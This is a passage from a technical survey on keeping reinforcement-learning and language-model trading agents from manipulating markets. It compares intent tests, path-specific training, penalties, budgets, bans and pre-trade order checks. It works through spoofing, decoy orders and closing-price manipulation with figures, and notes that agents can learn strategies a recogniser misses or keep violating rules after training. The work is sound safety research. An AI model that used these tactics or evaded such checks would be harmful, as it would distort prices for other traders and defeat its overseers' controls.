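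Fischel and Ross thought such round trips would lose money on average, which would make a ban unnecessary. Fox and colleagues reply that traders can sometimes predict when the price will respond unequally to the purchase and the sale. Before an earnings announcement, for example, dealers fear informed traders and adjust their quotes more after each order. A trader can also send small orders to find out whether the order book is thin on one side. In a study of stock-index futures that Fox and colleagues cite, eight high-frequency traders regularly lost money on small orders and at times made a lot on large ones. Fox and colleagues would punish a profitable round trip if the trader had first tested the market in this way. But they see no observable difference between a manipulator who trades before an earnings announcement and an investor who has done good research.

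Their remaining category is open-market manipulation by someone with an external interest, such as the contracts in the closing example. They would impose sanctions whenever someone buys just before the price determines the value of such an interest. A program can check this rule without estimating what the price would have been otherwise, but it must know who benefits. John Mulheren's firm bought 75,000 shares of Gulf & Western as the price rose from 44.75 to 45 dollars, and lost 64,406 dollars on the day. Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn then sold 6.7 million shares back to the company at 45, which brought them about 1.68 million dollars more than the earlier price would have. A jury found that Mulheren had bought the shares as a favour to Boesky, but an appeals court overturned the conviction. A program that examined only Mulheren's accounts would have found only a loss.

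### A hedger and an informed trader

Now suppose two other traders make the same purchase at the close. One is a fund whose contracts on 100,000 shares expire at the closing average. It wants to keep a tenth of that exposure, so it buys 10,000 shares as the contracts expire. The other has worked out that the share is really worth 50.21 and happens to hold the same contracts. The results in dollars are:

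| | Manipulator | Hedger | Informed trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, at unmoved prices | −100 | −100 | 1,900 |
| Added purchase cost | −500 | −500 | −500 |
| Linked contracts | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 2,400 | 2,400 | 4,400 |

The hedger's figures are identical to the manipulator's, so no test based only on these amounts can tell them apart. The definitions classify the three traders as follows.

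| Condition | Manipulator | Hedger | Informed trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes solely from moving the price | Met | Met | Not met |
| Loss on the shares, larger gain on the contracts | Met | Met | Not met at the trader's own valuation |
| Less accurate prices and less liquidity | Probably not met | Probably not met | Not met |
| Purchase just before the contracts settle | Met | Met | Met |

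Researchers disagree about the hedger. Fox and colleagues think it would be "highly coincidental" for a trader with an external interest to buy at that moment for another reason. In slides for a 2009 talk, Kyle and Viswanathan describe such a reason. When contracts settle in cash, the trader's exposure disappears, and buying the asset at the settlement price restores it. They call this "punching the close" and consider it as harmless as taking delivery of a commodity. Ledgerwood and colleagues accept that hedging can resemble manipulation and would excuse losses with a legitimate business purpose, but someone still has to judge whether the purpose is legitimate.

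The informed trader creates a different problem, because an agent with a good forecast can use its honest profit to pay for manipulation. Suppose each share it buys raises its average purchase price by 0.000005 dollars and the closing average by 0.000003, which fits the figures above. Its results then depend on how much it buys:

| Shares bought | Profit on the shares | Gain on the contracts |
|---|---|---|
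| 19,000 | 1,805 | 5,700 |
| 38,000 | 0 | 11,400 |
| 49,000 | −2,695 | 14,700 |

The agent does best by buying 19,000 shares if it has no contracts and 49,000 if it has them. Even if the developer heavily penalises losses on the shares, the agent can buy 38,000, twice what its forecast justifies, without incurring a penalty. Measuring $L$ against the best alternative penalises that purchase, because buying 38,000 shares gives up 1,805 dollars of profit. To find that alternative, the developer can train a second agent with the same inputs but no contracts.

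The same comparison helps test a defence that human traders can nearly always raise. Ledgerwood and Carpenter point out that the condominium seller could claim to have known of defects in the unit or expected prices to fall generally. A person's private beliefs are hard to check, but a developer has a record of everything the agent could observe. A separate model, trained on sessions in which the agent did not trade, can estimate the share's future price from those observations. The developer can also average over many sessions, which matters because about half of all trades in a fair market lose money.

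DRW's bids for swap futures would probably pass this test, since the firm considered the futures too cheap. If it was right, any bids that were filled would have made money without the firm's other positions. According to LexBlog, the court based its decision partly on the bids' "legitimate economic rationale".

### Why spoofing leaves no losing trade

Looking for a deliberate loss does not detect spoofing, because the false orders are not meant to trade. Fox, Glosten and Guan (2022), in *Spoofing and its Regulation*, describe a spoofer who uses decoys to get a small order filled at the best bid and then another at the best ask, earning the spread on each pair of trades. The loss $L$ is zero unless a decoy trades by accident.

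Splitting the profit can also fail here. If the spoofer buys 1,000 shares at 50.00 and sells them at 50.02, it makes 20 dollars. Those prices were the best bid and ask before it acted, so the formula assigns all 20 dollars to the first sum, as it would for an honest market maker. The decoys changed whether the small orders traded but not the prices they traded at. To detect this, the developer has to rerun the session without the decoys and let the simulated traders decide again whether to trade. Splitting the profit works better on the agent that saved 200 dollars with a decoy before buying 10,000 shares, because the decoy lowered the prices that agent paid.

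Ledgerwood and Carpenter recognise that some triggers cost the manipulator nothing. In outright fraud, the victims make the losing trades. A trigger can even be profitable by itself if the trader has market power. KeySpan, a New York electricity supplier, had a swap that paid more when capacity prices rose, and its own high bids raised them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found no manipulation because the bids were neither fraudulent nor loss-making, but the Justice Department later obtained $12 million from KeySpan under antitrust law.

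*The Intersection of Market Manipulation Law and Monopolization Under the Sherman Act* (Ledgerwood, Keyte and colleagues, 2019) later defined manipulation more broadly, as injecting information into the market so that supply or demand departs "falsely" or "artificially" from fundamentals. This definition includes decoys, but it also brings back the vague terms that the loss test was supposed to replace.

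### Formal definitions of intent

Computer scientists have tried to define intent directly, in terms a program can evaluate. A 2018 definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner starts from what the agent would do if it no longer had to cause the effect. In simplified form, an agent following strategy $\pi$ intends to move the benchmark if

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] \;\le\; \max_{\pi' \ne \pi}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(\pi';\, \beta^{\pi})\bigr],$$

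where $U(\pi';\beta^{\pi})$ is what another strategy would earn if the benchmark were guaranteed to end up where $\pi$ would have put it. The manipulator earns 2,400 dollars by buying. If the benchmark is going to rise by three cents anyway, it can skip the purchase and earn 3,000, so it intended the rise. Phillips's conduct fits this pattern, because he stopped once the rate had passed 12.50.

A related test makes the effect worthless and checks whether the strategy changes. Here, setting $\psi$ to zero would cut the informed trader's purchase from 49,000 shares to 19,000, so the trader was buying the other 30,000 to move the benchmark.

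For the hedger, the answer depends on which alternatives the developer considers. Suppose keeping the exposure is worth 1,000 dollars to the fund. With the rise guaranteed, the fund earns 3,400 by buying at the close and 3,000 by not buying, so it still buys, and the rise looks unintended. But it could also wait until after the close and pay only 50.02, earning 3,900 minus the cost of going without the exposure until then. If the reward puts that cost below 500 dollars, the fund would rather wait, so by this test it bought at the close to move the benchmark. If the cost is higher, the fund had a genuine reason to buy at the close. The test therefore separates the hedger from the manipulator only as well as the reward measures the hedger's risk.

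Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) draws on criminal law and leaves its definitions semi-formal so that they do not depend on one type of AI. Under Ashton's criteria, an agent can intend only results it could foresee, but the results can be unlikely and the agent need not achieve them, so a decoy that works once in a hundred attempts would count. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) proposes a definition that, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, is based on what the agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed. The paper finds that its definition satisfies several of Ashton's criteria that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's does not. The new definition also uses the agent's own model of the world, so an agent that wrongly believed its orders would move the price could still intend to move it.

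Many trading agents have no explicit model of the world. The Q-learning agents in Byrd's experiment learned the value of each action without representing why it was profitable. If a developer guarantees that the benchmark will rise but the agent cannot observe the guarantee, it will keep buying as it learned to in training. So the developer has to retrain it in a simulator where the benchmark rises regardless of the agent's trades, and compare the new strategy with the original. Training results vary by chance, so the developer has to train each version several times.

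The developer can test a decoy order in two ways. One is to guarantee that other traders will lower their quotes even without the order. A spoofer then has no reason to post it, which shows that it intended the price change. American spoofing law, however, requires an intent to cancel, which the developer can test better by guaranteeing that the order will trade. A genuine seller would still post it, but a spoofer would not, because it would end up selling 20,000 shares it wanted to keep.

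All of these tests concern effects the agent was trying to bring about. Criminal law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects a person knows are practically certain. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds definitions of oblique intent to two existing formal accounts of intent, and these definitions can be applied without knowing what the agent values. They would apply to an agent that foresees that it will distort a benchmark but gains nothing from the distortion. They could also cover almost every large buyer, including the hedger, because a large purchase is practically certain to raise the price.

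### Training as if influence earned nothing

A designer can try to remove the incentive to manipulate beforehand instead of testing for intent after training. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The designer draws a diagram of how the agent's actions lead to its reward and marks the parts that the agent should not use to increase that reward. Training then calculates the reward as if the agent's actions had not affected those parts.

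In the closing example, the agent's orders affect its reward through the shares it buys and through the benchmark. The designer keeps the first path and blocks the second by paying the contracts at $\beta^0$:

$$U_{\text{path}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t q_t\,(v - P_t) + \psi\,\beta^0\Bigr].$$

The last term no longer depends on what the agent does. The manipulator now loses 600 dollars by buying and learns not to, while the informed trader buys 19,000 shares. The hedger still buys at the close if its reward includes the 1,000-dollar value of the exposure and waiting would cost more than 500 dollars. In this simple case, the result is the same as leaving the contracts out of the reward, and the designer does not need to estimate $\beta^0$.

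The method is more useful when the agent profits within a single market, though the designer has to choose the price paths carefully. If training used unmoved prices for every trade, the informed trader would appear to make 19 cents on every share, however many it bought, and would place enormous orders. One solution is to charge the agent the actual price when it buys but credit only the unmoved price when it sells. The round trip that earned 2,000 dollars in Fox and colleagues' example would then count as a loss of 5,500 dollars. Lawful round trips would also look less profitable than they are, so the agent would make fewer of them.

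Decoy orders require a more detailed causal model. The designer has to price the agent's purchase at the quotes that would have prevailed if the agent had made the purchase without placing the decoy. The simulator must therefore separate how other traders react to resting orders from how they react to trades. For a spoofing market maker, it must also determine which of the agent's small orders would still have traded without the decoy. The agent can still learn to profit through any causal path that the designer leaves out of the diagram.

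Path-specific training also gives the agent no reason to avoid moving prices by accident. Farquhar and colleagues intend it for things likely to stay safe as long as nobody tries to influence them. A closing average does not fully fit, because any large purchase affects it. The informed trader's purchase of 19,000 shares still raises the average by 5.7 cents, and the firm collects 5,700 dollars on its contracts from whoever holds the other side.

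## Choosing between a penalty, a budget and a ban

Suppose the designer has chosen a measure $C$ of the manipulation in a session, such as the number of decoy orders, a recogniser's score or an estimated price distortion. If $R$ is the session's profit, training can use the measure as a penalty,

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R - \lambda C],$$

as a budget,

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d,$$

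or as a ban,

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad C = 0 \ \text{on every path}.$$

The designer sets the weight $\lambda$ for a penalty, or the average amount of manipulation allowed, $d$, for a budget. A ban must hold on every path, meaning every possible course of a session, whatever other traders do.

Researchers call the budget version a constrained Markov decision process. They usually solve it by starting with a penalty and adjusting its weight after each batch of sessions:

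$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\bigr).$$

Here $\hat C$ is the batch average and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises when the agent is over the budget and falls when it is under.

For the agent buying 10,000 shares, a decoy saves 200 dollars, so a fixed penalty must exceed 200 dollars to stop the agent from using one. Under a budget of 0.1 decoys per session, the agent's best strategy is to place a decoy in a random tenth of sessions, which saves 20 dollars per session on average.

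Training may not find that strategy, because the weight moves back and forth around 200. The agent always spoofs when the weight is just below 200, which raises the weight by $0.9\eta$ per update, and never spoofs when it is just above, which lowers it by $0.1\eta$. The agent therefore meets the budget on average over training, but the version the firm saves at the end may spoof in every session. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) avoids this by mixing the policies from many updates.

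Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalty weights hit the target, but an adjustable weight did for 15 of 20 step sizes. They add that lowering a penalty weight relaxes the rule but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see a change to a stated limit. They accept penalties for stand-in quantities that have no clear threshold, and many measures of manipulation are of this kind.

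### A penalty as a price

Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets* (2020), model a trader who weighs the gains from spoofing against expected fines. An investor has five minutes to sell 30 Intel shares, one at a time, and can post decoy buy orders large enough to make the book buy-heavy. The investor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\text{sale proceeds} - \phi_q\!\int Q_u^2\,du - \phi_f\!\int c_u\,du\Bigr],$$

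where $Q_u$ is the number of shares still held, $\phi_q$ is the investor's dislike of holding them, and $c_u$ is 1 while the decoys are in the book and 0 otherwise. The expected fine is thus $\phi_f$ dollars per second of spoofing.

In Nasdaq data from October 2017, market orders to buy Intel stock arrived about five times as often when the order book was buy-heavy as when it was neutral. The model assumes that traders respond to decoys just as they do to genuine orders. The table gives averages over 10,000 simulations, with proceeds in dollars before any fine.

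| Expected fine per second | Proceeds | Decoy shares that traded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,011.82 | 9.6 |
| 0.027 | 3,006.76 | 4.5 |
| 0.04 | 2,999.69 | 0 |
| Spoofing not available | 2,999.69 | 0 |

With no fine, spoofing earned an extra 12.13 dollars, or about 4 cents per second. A fine of 2.7 cents per second reduced the spoofing, and a fine of 4 cents ended it. The fine needed to stop spoofing depends on the investor's gain, not on the harm to others. In a similar simulation without a fine, spoofing raised the final price by 52 cents on average, but the objective does not include the cost to other buyers.

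The risk that a decoy order would trade did not deter this investor, who resold most of the shares bought this way at a profit. In Fabre and Challet's model, however, that risk is the only deterrent.

Some evidence suggests that real sanctions deter spoofing too. Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023) find that spoofing fell after the SEC published litigation releases. But fines can come late. American regulators fined JPMorgan $920 million in 2020 for eight years of manipulation, as Williams and Skrzypacz recount, or about $115 million a year. A penalty in training can follow within the same session, which makes it much easier for the agent to learn from. But the penalty is still finite, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) warns that if rewards have no upper limit, an agent may always find one large enough to justify a violation. Its design therefore estimates rewards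 and violations separately.

Some training methods make the size of the penalty almost irrelevant. Developers often train language-model agents with a method called GRPO, which has the agent attempt each task several times and standardises the rewards within the group. If one attempt in eight breaks a rule and scores $-P$ while the others score 1, the bad attempt's standardised score is $-\sqrt{7}$, about −2.65, whatever the value of $P$. The penalty has no effect in groups where no attempt breaks a rule.

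Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TAP* on harmless requests where a hidden hazard occasionally made the quickest action damaging. Multiplying the negative rewards by 4 or 8 still left violations in most hazardous cases. On one benchmark, a model caused harm in 31% of hazardous cases before training, 86% after GRPO and 91% after GRPO with an adjustable weight. A method that gives the worst attempts exponentially more influence reduced the rate to zero, but on another benchmark the same model still caused harm in 67% of hazardous cases.

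### When the recogniser makes mistakes

Suppose manipulation earns an agent 100 and a recogniser flags it nine times in ten. A penalty $F$ deters it only if $0.9F$ exceeds 100, so $F$ must be more than about 111. Suppose the recogniser also flags one honest action in a hundred, and each honest action earns 1. The expected penalty on an honest action is at least 1.11, which is more than the action earns, so the agent stops trading altogether. *RLVP* (2026) describes a similar "inaction trap", in which agents trained on penalties alone completed no tasks in any run.

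If manipulation gains $g$ and the recogniser flags it with probability $p$, while an honest action earns $h$ and the recogniser flags it with probability $q$, a workable penalty has to satisfy

$$\frac{g}{p} < F < \frac{h}{q}.$$

Such a penalty exists only if $q/p$ is smaller than $h/g$. In the example, the false-alarm rate must be below 0.9%. At 0.5%, any penalty between 111 and 200 works. If the gain from manipulation were 1,000 instead of 100, the rate would have to be below 0.09%.

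A budget has the same problem. Suppose a session offers 100 honest actions and one chance to manipulate, and the designer allows an average of one flag per session. An agent that takes all the honest actions averages one flag and earns 100. An agent that manipulates once and takes only ten honest actions also averages one flag, but earns 110.

The designer can do better by cancelling the profit from a flagged action as well as charging a penalty. Manipulation is then worth $0.1\times100 - 0.9F$ on average, which is negative once $F$ exceeds about 11. An honest action is worth $0.99 - 0.01F$, which stays positive until $F$ reaches 99. Byrd's reward formula only reduced the profit, so manipulation in this example would still be worth 10 on average. However, the designer has to work out which profits came from the flagged action, which is difficult when a decoy affects several later trades.

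These calculations assume that every attempt is equally likely to be flagged. No penalty on flagged actions will stop an agent that has learned to use only the strategies the recogniser misses.

### What a budget permits

A budget fits market abuse law poorly, because a single order can be spoofing and an attempt can be an offence even if it fails. A budget of 0.1 decoys per session permits about 25 in a year of 250 trading days. A firm that wrote down this limit would also be recording that it expected its agent to spoof.

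If a budget limits only average manipulation, a trading agent could spoof in a thinly traded stock and offset this with clean sessions in Apple. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) addresses a similar problem. In its setting, the best policy under an average budget may exceed the budget in some contexts as long as it stays below it in others. The paper therefore measures violations by adding up only the amounts above the budget, so clean rounds cannot compensate for rounds that exceed it.

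Violations can also cluster in a few sessions. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared training methods in a survival game with rules such as not killing harmless animals. When they matched agents by average score, the worst tenth of episodes looked like this:

| Training method | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
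|---|---|
| Fixed penalty weight | 2.20 |
| Budget of one violation on average | 1.14 |
| Limit of one violation in each episode | 1.04 |

The per-episode method gives the agent almost no credit for its score once it exceeds the limit. For an episode with score $R$ and $v$ violations, of which the designer tolerates $k$, the agent receives

$$\frac{R}{1+e^{-12(k+0.5-v)}} - \rho v.$$

The fraction is close to $R$ while $v$ is within the limit and close to zero afterwards.

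A trading firm could not use this formula unchanged, because trading sessions often lose money. With $k=0$ and $\rho=10$, a session that loses 500 dollars scores about −499 if it is clean and −11 if the agent spoofs once. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* raises the same objection to multiplying rewards by zero after a violation. The designer can avoid this by applying the fraction only to profits and counting losses in full.

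A budget makes more sense when the measure is a proxy for manipulation, such as the number of shares cancelled, that also counts lawful conduct. The agent can then use its allowance lawfully, although it may still use all of it on decoy orders.

### A budget of zero

In theory, setting the budget $d$ to zero is the same as a ban, which seems to solve the legal problem. $C$ cannot be negative, so its average can be zero only if the agent practically never manipulates.

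With an estimated measure, however, honest trading also scores above zero. If the recogniser flags 1% of honest actions, only an agent that never trades can meet a budget of zero. During training, the weight can never fall, because $\hat C - 0$ is never negative. Every false alarm raises it until the agent stops trading. Ramirez and colleagues note that a weight that keeps growing often means the constraint cannot be satisfied.

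Even a perfect measure of manipulation leaves sampling error. If an agent does not manipulate the market in 1,000 test sessions, the upper 95% confidence limit for its true rate is about 0.3% of sessions. At that rate, it would have a 53% chance of manipulating the market at least once in 250 trading days.

Liu and colleagues show that if small violations of the budget are acceptable, their algorithm needs about as many episodes as learning without a constraint. If no violations are acceptable, the number of episodes grows in proportion to $1/\zeta^2$, where the slack $\zeta$ is the budget minus the lowest average cost any policy can achieve, so halving the slack quadruples the episodes. The algorithm avoids violations by aiming below the budget. This is impossible when the budget is zero, so they assume a positive one.

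A better algorithm would not remove this dependence in general. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that, in a related setting, any algorithm in a broad class needs data in proportion to $1/\zeta^2$ in the worst case. These results concern policies that both comply and earn nearly as much as possible, since an agent can comply without any training by never trading.

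### Limits on probability and the worst case

The designer can instead limit the probability that a session contains any manipulation:

$$\Pr(C > 0) \le \delta.$$

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) studies constraints of this kind for robots, including a drone that must avoid collisions. It proves that, under certain conditions, violations during training are very likely to stay within a margin that depends on the bias of the estimates and on sampling error. A designer who wants exact compliance can tighten the limit by that margin.

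Reducing the margin can take many simulated sessions. For a limit of 1%, their formula requires about 86,000 sessions per update to estimate the violation rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and that error is as large as the limit. Estimating how to improve the policy takes even more sessions. Adding sessions does not reduce bias, which for a trading agent would include any manipulation the recogniser consistently misses.

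This kind of limit also treats a session with 50 decoys the same as a session with one, so once the agent has posted the first decoy, it has no reason to avoid posting more. Adding a budget on the number of decoys gives it a reason.

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) limits the largest cost at any point on a path. It proves that adjusting a penalty weight may fail to find the best policy under such a limit, even in a problem with two states. Its alternative method tries to reduce the largest cost while that cost is above the limit, and to increase the reward otherwise. The method also requires the limit to hold in every model within a fixed distance of the simulator. For a trading agent, those models could include markets where other traders react twice as strongly to large orders as they do in the simulator. This would help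 when the simulator underestimates distortion, provided the real market is within that distance.

The trained version averages over chance events, though, so it is equivalent to a true worst-case limit only when outcomes are not random. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) notes that with a finite number of training episodes, a designer can expect compliance only with some probability.

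An agent that learns a ban by trial and error also breaks it while learning. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), the agent receives a signal when it has caused damage, and it identifies all unsafe actions in finite expected time. Such trial and error is acceptable in a simulator, but on a live exchange some of the trials could be offences.

### Rules that software can check before an order goes out

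The dependable way to enforce a ban is to make the action impossible. In *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), the program that turns the agent's output into orders caps the number of shares per step. Another method, called masking, removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) finds that trading research often masks actions only when the agent acts, not when it calculates what to learn. An agent trained this way may overvalue a situation because it counts profits from actions it cannot take.

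Software can block an order only if it has the necessary facts when the agent sends it.

| Rule | Can software decide when the agent sends the order? |
|---|---|
| No trades against the firm's own resting orders | Yes, if it can see all the firm's orders |
| No violating bids or offers | Yes |
| Caps on order size or number of price levels | Yes, but these are precautions and not legal definitions |
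| No trading just before a price settles the firm's contracts | Yes, if it knows the firm's positions |
| No wash trades through an associate | No, because the other side is usually unknown |
| No orders intended for cancellation | No, because the cancellation comes later |
| No misleading signals, artificial prices or disorderly close | Only by forecasting the effect on other traders and prices |

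The rules in the first four rows suit a ban. For the others, the designer has to use penalties or budgets after the event, or ban something the manipulation requires.

Nandi and colleagues took the last approach with spoofing. Their surveillance rules flag a spoof only after a trade on the opposite side and a cancellation, so their order checks limited the size of orders, the total quantity on each side and the number of price levels. Most of Claude Sonnet 5.5's rejected orders broke these limits, 63 on price levels and 9 on total quantity. The controls reduced the model's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. The software never blocked a cancellation, but it could reject new orders when an agent had cancelled more than 90% of its recent ones.

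A designer could also block the trade that makes a decoy profitable. When a large sell order arrives, the software cannot determine whether the agent will cancel it, but it can refuse the agent's purchases while the order is in the book. After a cancellation, the block would have to continue until other traders' quotes had recovered. It would stop the agent from profiting from the decoy in that market, but it would also stop a market maker from offering large quantities on both sides at once.

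## Keeping market making, hedging and other lawful trading possible

Some lawful orders resemble manipulation, such as when a market maker offers to buy and sell large quantities at the same time. The table lists four kinds of lawful conduct, the penalties each would wrongly trigger, and the evidence that would clear the trader.

| Lawful conduct | Penalty that misfires | Evidence that would clear the trader |
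|---|---|---|
| A market maker cancels constantly and quotes more eagerly on one side | Charge on cancellations, or on the difference between the two sides | Its inventory before each quote, if the eager side would reduce it |
| A hedger trades heavily just before a contract settles | Ban on trading near settlement, or penalty on losing trades that help another position | A hedge calculation dated before the trades |
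| A large investor moves the price | Penalty on price impact or distortion | A forecast or client order dated before the trades, and shares the investor keeps |
| A trader sends small orders to find hidden buyers or sellers | Charge per message, or penalty on small losses before a large trade | A larger trade in the same direction that the trader does not reverse |

Most of this evidence concerns what the trader planned before sending the order. It is in the firm's records and not in the exchange's data.

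### Evidence about inventory, hedges and intentions

Suppose a market maker has bought more shares than it wants. It will offer shares eagerly and bid for more reluctantly, and a penalty on uneven quotes would discourage this ordinary way of reducing risk. The spoofing market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model did the opposite, posting a large buy order when it wanted to sell. Let $I$ be the agent's holdings, $I^*$ the holdings it wants, and $B$ the number of shares it displays for purchase minus the number it displays for sale. Quotes that would move the agent towards its target satisfy

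$$(I - I^*)\,B \le 0.$$

The decoy fails this test because the agent is 10,000 shares below its target but displays 20,000 for sale, which makes the product positive. The test works only if a separate program sets the target $I^*$ before the agent quotes, since an agent that chose its own target could always report one that matched its orders.

Ledgerwood and Verlinda's *Derivatives' Roles in Manipulation* applies the gain-to-loss test to hedgers. Derivatives that gain no more than the price-moving trades lose are acting as a hedge. Suppose a fund buys 10,000 shares at the close, loses 600 dollars on them and raises the closing average by three cents. If it holds contracts on 10,000 shares, it gains 300 dollars on the contracts and passes. But if it had planned to buy 50,000 shares, bought contracts on that many and then cut its order to 10,000, it gains 1,500 dollars and fails. Ledgerwood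 and Verlinda acknowledge that a firm can become over-hedged this way, and would decide such cases by the firm's intent. A dated record of the original order would support the fund.

The firm's needs are also evidence of whether a trade is a hedge. In a case against Kraft, the CFTC alleged that the food company bought wheat futures near expiry for more wheat than it could use or take delivery of. A designer could compare a hedging agent's purchases with the amount of wheat the company's mills require. Ledgerwood and Verlinda argue that speculators who hold derivatives but don't trade in the market that sets the derivatives' price should face no liability unless they collude with someone who does. A penalty on linked positions should therefore apply only when the firm also trades in that market.

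Large investors and traders who probe for liquidity are harder to distinguish from manipulators, because their orders are meant to affect or reveal the price. Dolgopolov argues in *The Doctrinal Quandary of Manipulative Practices in Securities Markets* that a definition of manipulation should consider both price discovery and the supply of liquidity, and treats exploratory trading as an example of price discovery. This is compatible with Fox and colleagues' proposal to punish profitable round trips that follow such probing, if the designer waits to see what the agent does next. An investor who probes, buys and keeps the shares has not made a round trip, but the designer may not know that for days.

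### Hedging options when the hedge moves the price

An options market maker quotes unevenly, trades heavily in the underlying share and gains or loses when that share's price moves. *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath, 2026) models a market maker that buys and sells call options with a strike of 98 on a share priced at 100. To hedge, it sends market orders for the share, which use up resting orders and move the price. In the paper's tests, 30% of that impact is permanent and the rest fades.

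A neural network chooses the quotes and the hedge. Its reward is its final wealth less two penalties, one for attracting too few trades and one for being badly hedged. The hedging penalty accumulates at a rate of

$$\kappa\,(q + i\,d)^2,$$

where the agent holds $q$ shares and $i$ options, each equivalent to $d$ shares. The weight $\kappa$ is 4 in the main tests.

When the agent started with 100 options sold, a full hedge would have required about 75 shares. It bought roughly 50, the most the simulated book offers at any one time, and then bid more eagerly than it offered to buy back options. It lost 232.6 on average, compared with 263.4 for a simple program that kept its spreads constant and hedged in full. When it started with 100 options bought, it offered them cheaply, needed a smaller hedge and earned 252.1, compared with 181.4 for the simple program. A penalty on uneven quotes would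 have discouraged part of this strategy, and a penalty on price impact would have heavily penalized the initial hedge.

Aubert and colleagues also try to establish when their model rules out manipulation. For a round trip in the share, with $V$ shares traded in $H$ orders, they prove that

$$\Pi \le -\tfrac12\,\delta V - cH,$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest possible spread and $c$ a fixed cost per order. They prove a similar result for an agent that buys shares shortly before a planned sale to raise the price. But $\Pi$ is what they call the pure execution profit, which leaves out every change in the midpoint, including changes the agent causes. Since manipulation in a single market often profits from those changes, the results establish only that trading has costs.

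The model's general form allows profitable round trips. Suppose the book has 100 shares for sale per dollar of price but buy orders for 2,000 per dollar, with the other values as in the main test. The agent buys ten shares 50 times, letting the book recover after each purchase, and the midpoint rises by 75 cents in total. The agent then sells all 500 shares at once into the deeper side. Its pure execution profit is −97.5, but its expected profit is about 94. In the market that Aubert and colleagues tested, both sides have the same constant depth, so buying and selling move the price equally and round trips should lose money, in line with Huberman and Stanzl's conditions.

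In the general model, other traders also become more likely to buy after the agent buys. The tests leave this effect out, but an agent could exploit it in a market where others follow its trades.

The remaining condition concerns expiry, when an agent holding options could push the share price to increase their payout. Aubert and colleagues prove that this loses money if

$$|i|\,L \le \delta\,m.$$

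Here $m$ is the number of shares on offer per dollar of price, and $L$ is the most the option's payout can change when the share price changes by a dollar, which is 1 for a call. In the main test, $\delta$ is 0.02 and $m$ is 100, so the condition covers at most two options. In a test with a thinner book, $m$ is 2.5 and the condition does not cover even one option. The proof also assumes that the book has constant depth. If the book has gaps, which the general model allows, a small order can move the price much further than the proof assumes.

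Above this limit, the agent may have a reason to manipulate. Suppose it holds 100 unhedged calls and buys 24 shares just before expiry, when the spread is at its minimum. The midpoint rises by 12 cents and the calls gain $12. Buying and reselling the shares costs $6.24, which leaves a profit of $5.76. The hedging penalty accumulates over time, so it does not deter this purchase, because the agent holds the extra shares only for an instant.

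The problem would not appear in the simulator, where the agent can trade only ten times a day and so makes its last purchase a tenth of a day before expiry. By expiry, the temporary impact of that purchase has almost disappeared, and the hedging penalty exceeds anything the agent could gain. If a firm later retrained the agent to trade every second, the incentive to manipulate would return.

Raising $\kappa$ is an expensive remedy. With 100 options sold at the start, the agent's average loss rose from 199.7 when $\kappa$ was 0.5 to 263.0 when it was 16. A more direct constraint would cap the unhedged part of the position at $\delta m/L$ shortly before expiry. The agent could then quote unevenly and hedge gradually for most of an option's life. Setting the cap would still require careful estimates of depth. Aubert and colleagues leave a fuller analysis of manipulation across linked markets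 to future research.

### Conditions that a program can check

Regulators have written exact conditions for a few lawful activities. A safe harbour is a set of conditions under which the law does not treat conduct as manipulation. The best-known American example is Rule 10b-18, which the SEC adopted in 1982 for companies that buy back their own shares. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purchases of certain equity securities by the issuer and others* (2022) translates almost directly into code:

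```
protected_today =
    the buyer is the company or an affiliated purchaser
    AND every purchase is of the company's common stock
    AND solicited purchases go through only one broker
    AND no purchase is the opening trade
    AND no purchase falls in the last CUTOFF minutes
    AND each price <= max(highest independent bid,
                          last independent trade price)
    AND shares bought today <= 25% of average daily volume

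CUTOFF = 10 if average daily trading >= $1 million
               and public float >= $150 million
         30 otherwise
```

The average covers the previous four calendar weeks, and the public float is the value of the shares outsiders hold. If any purchase breaks a condition, the company loses protection for all that day's purchases. Once a week it may make one large block purchase instead of following the volume limit, if it buys nothing else that day. After a market-wide trading halt, the time limits lift temporarily and the volume limit rises to 100%.

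Each condition blocks a recognisable tactic. Using a single broker, for example, avoids a false appearance of widespread buying, according to Free Writings' *What's the Deal?* (2020). The time limit would have excluded Donald Koch's late purchases of High Country and Cheviot shares, but the safe harbour could not have applied to him anyway because the companies were not the buyers.

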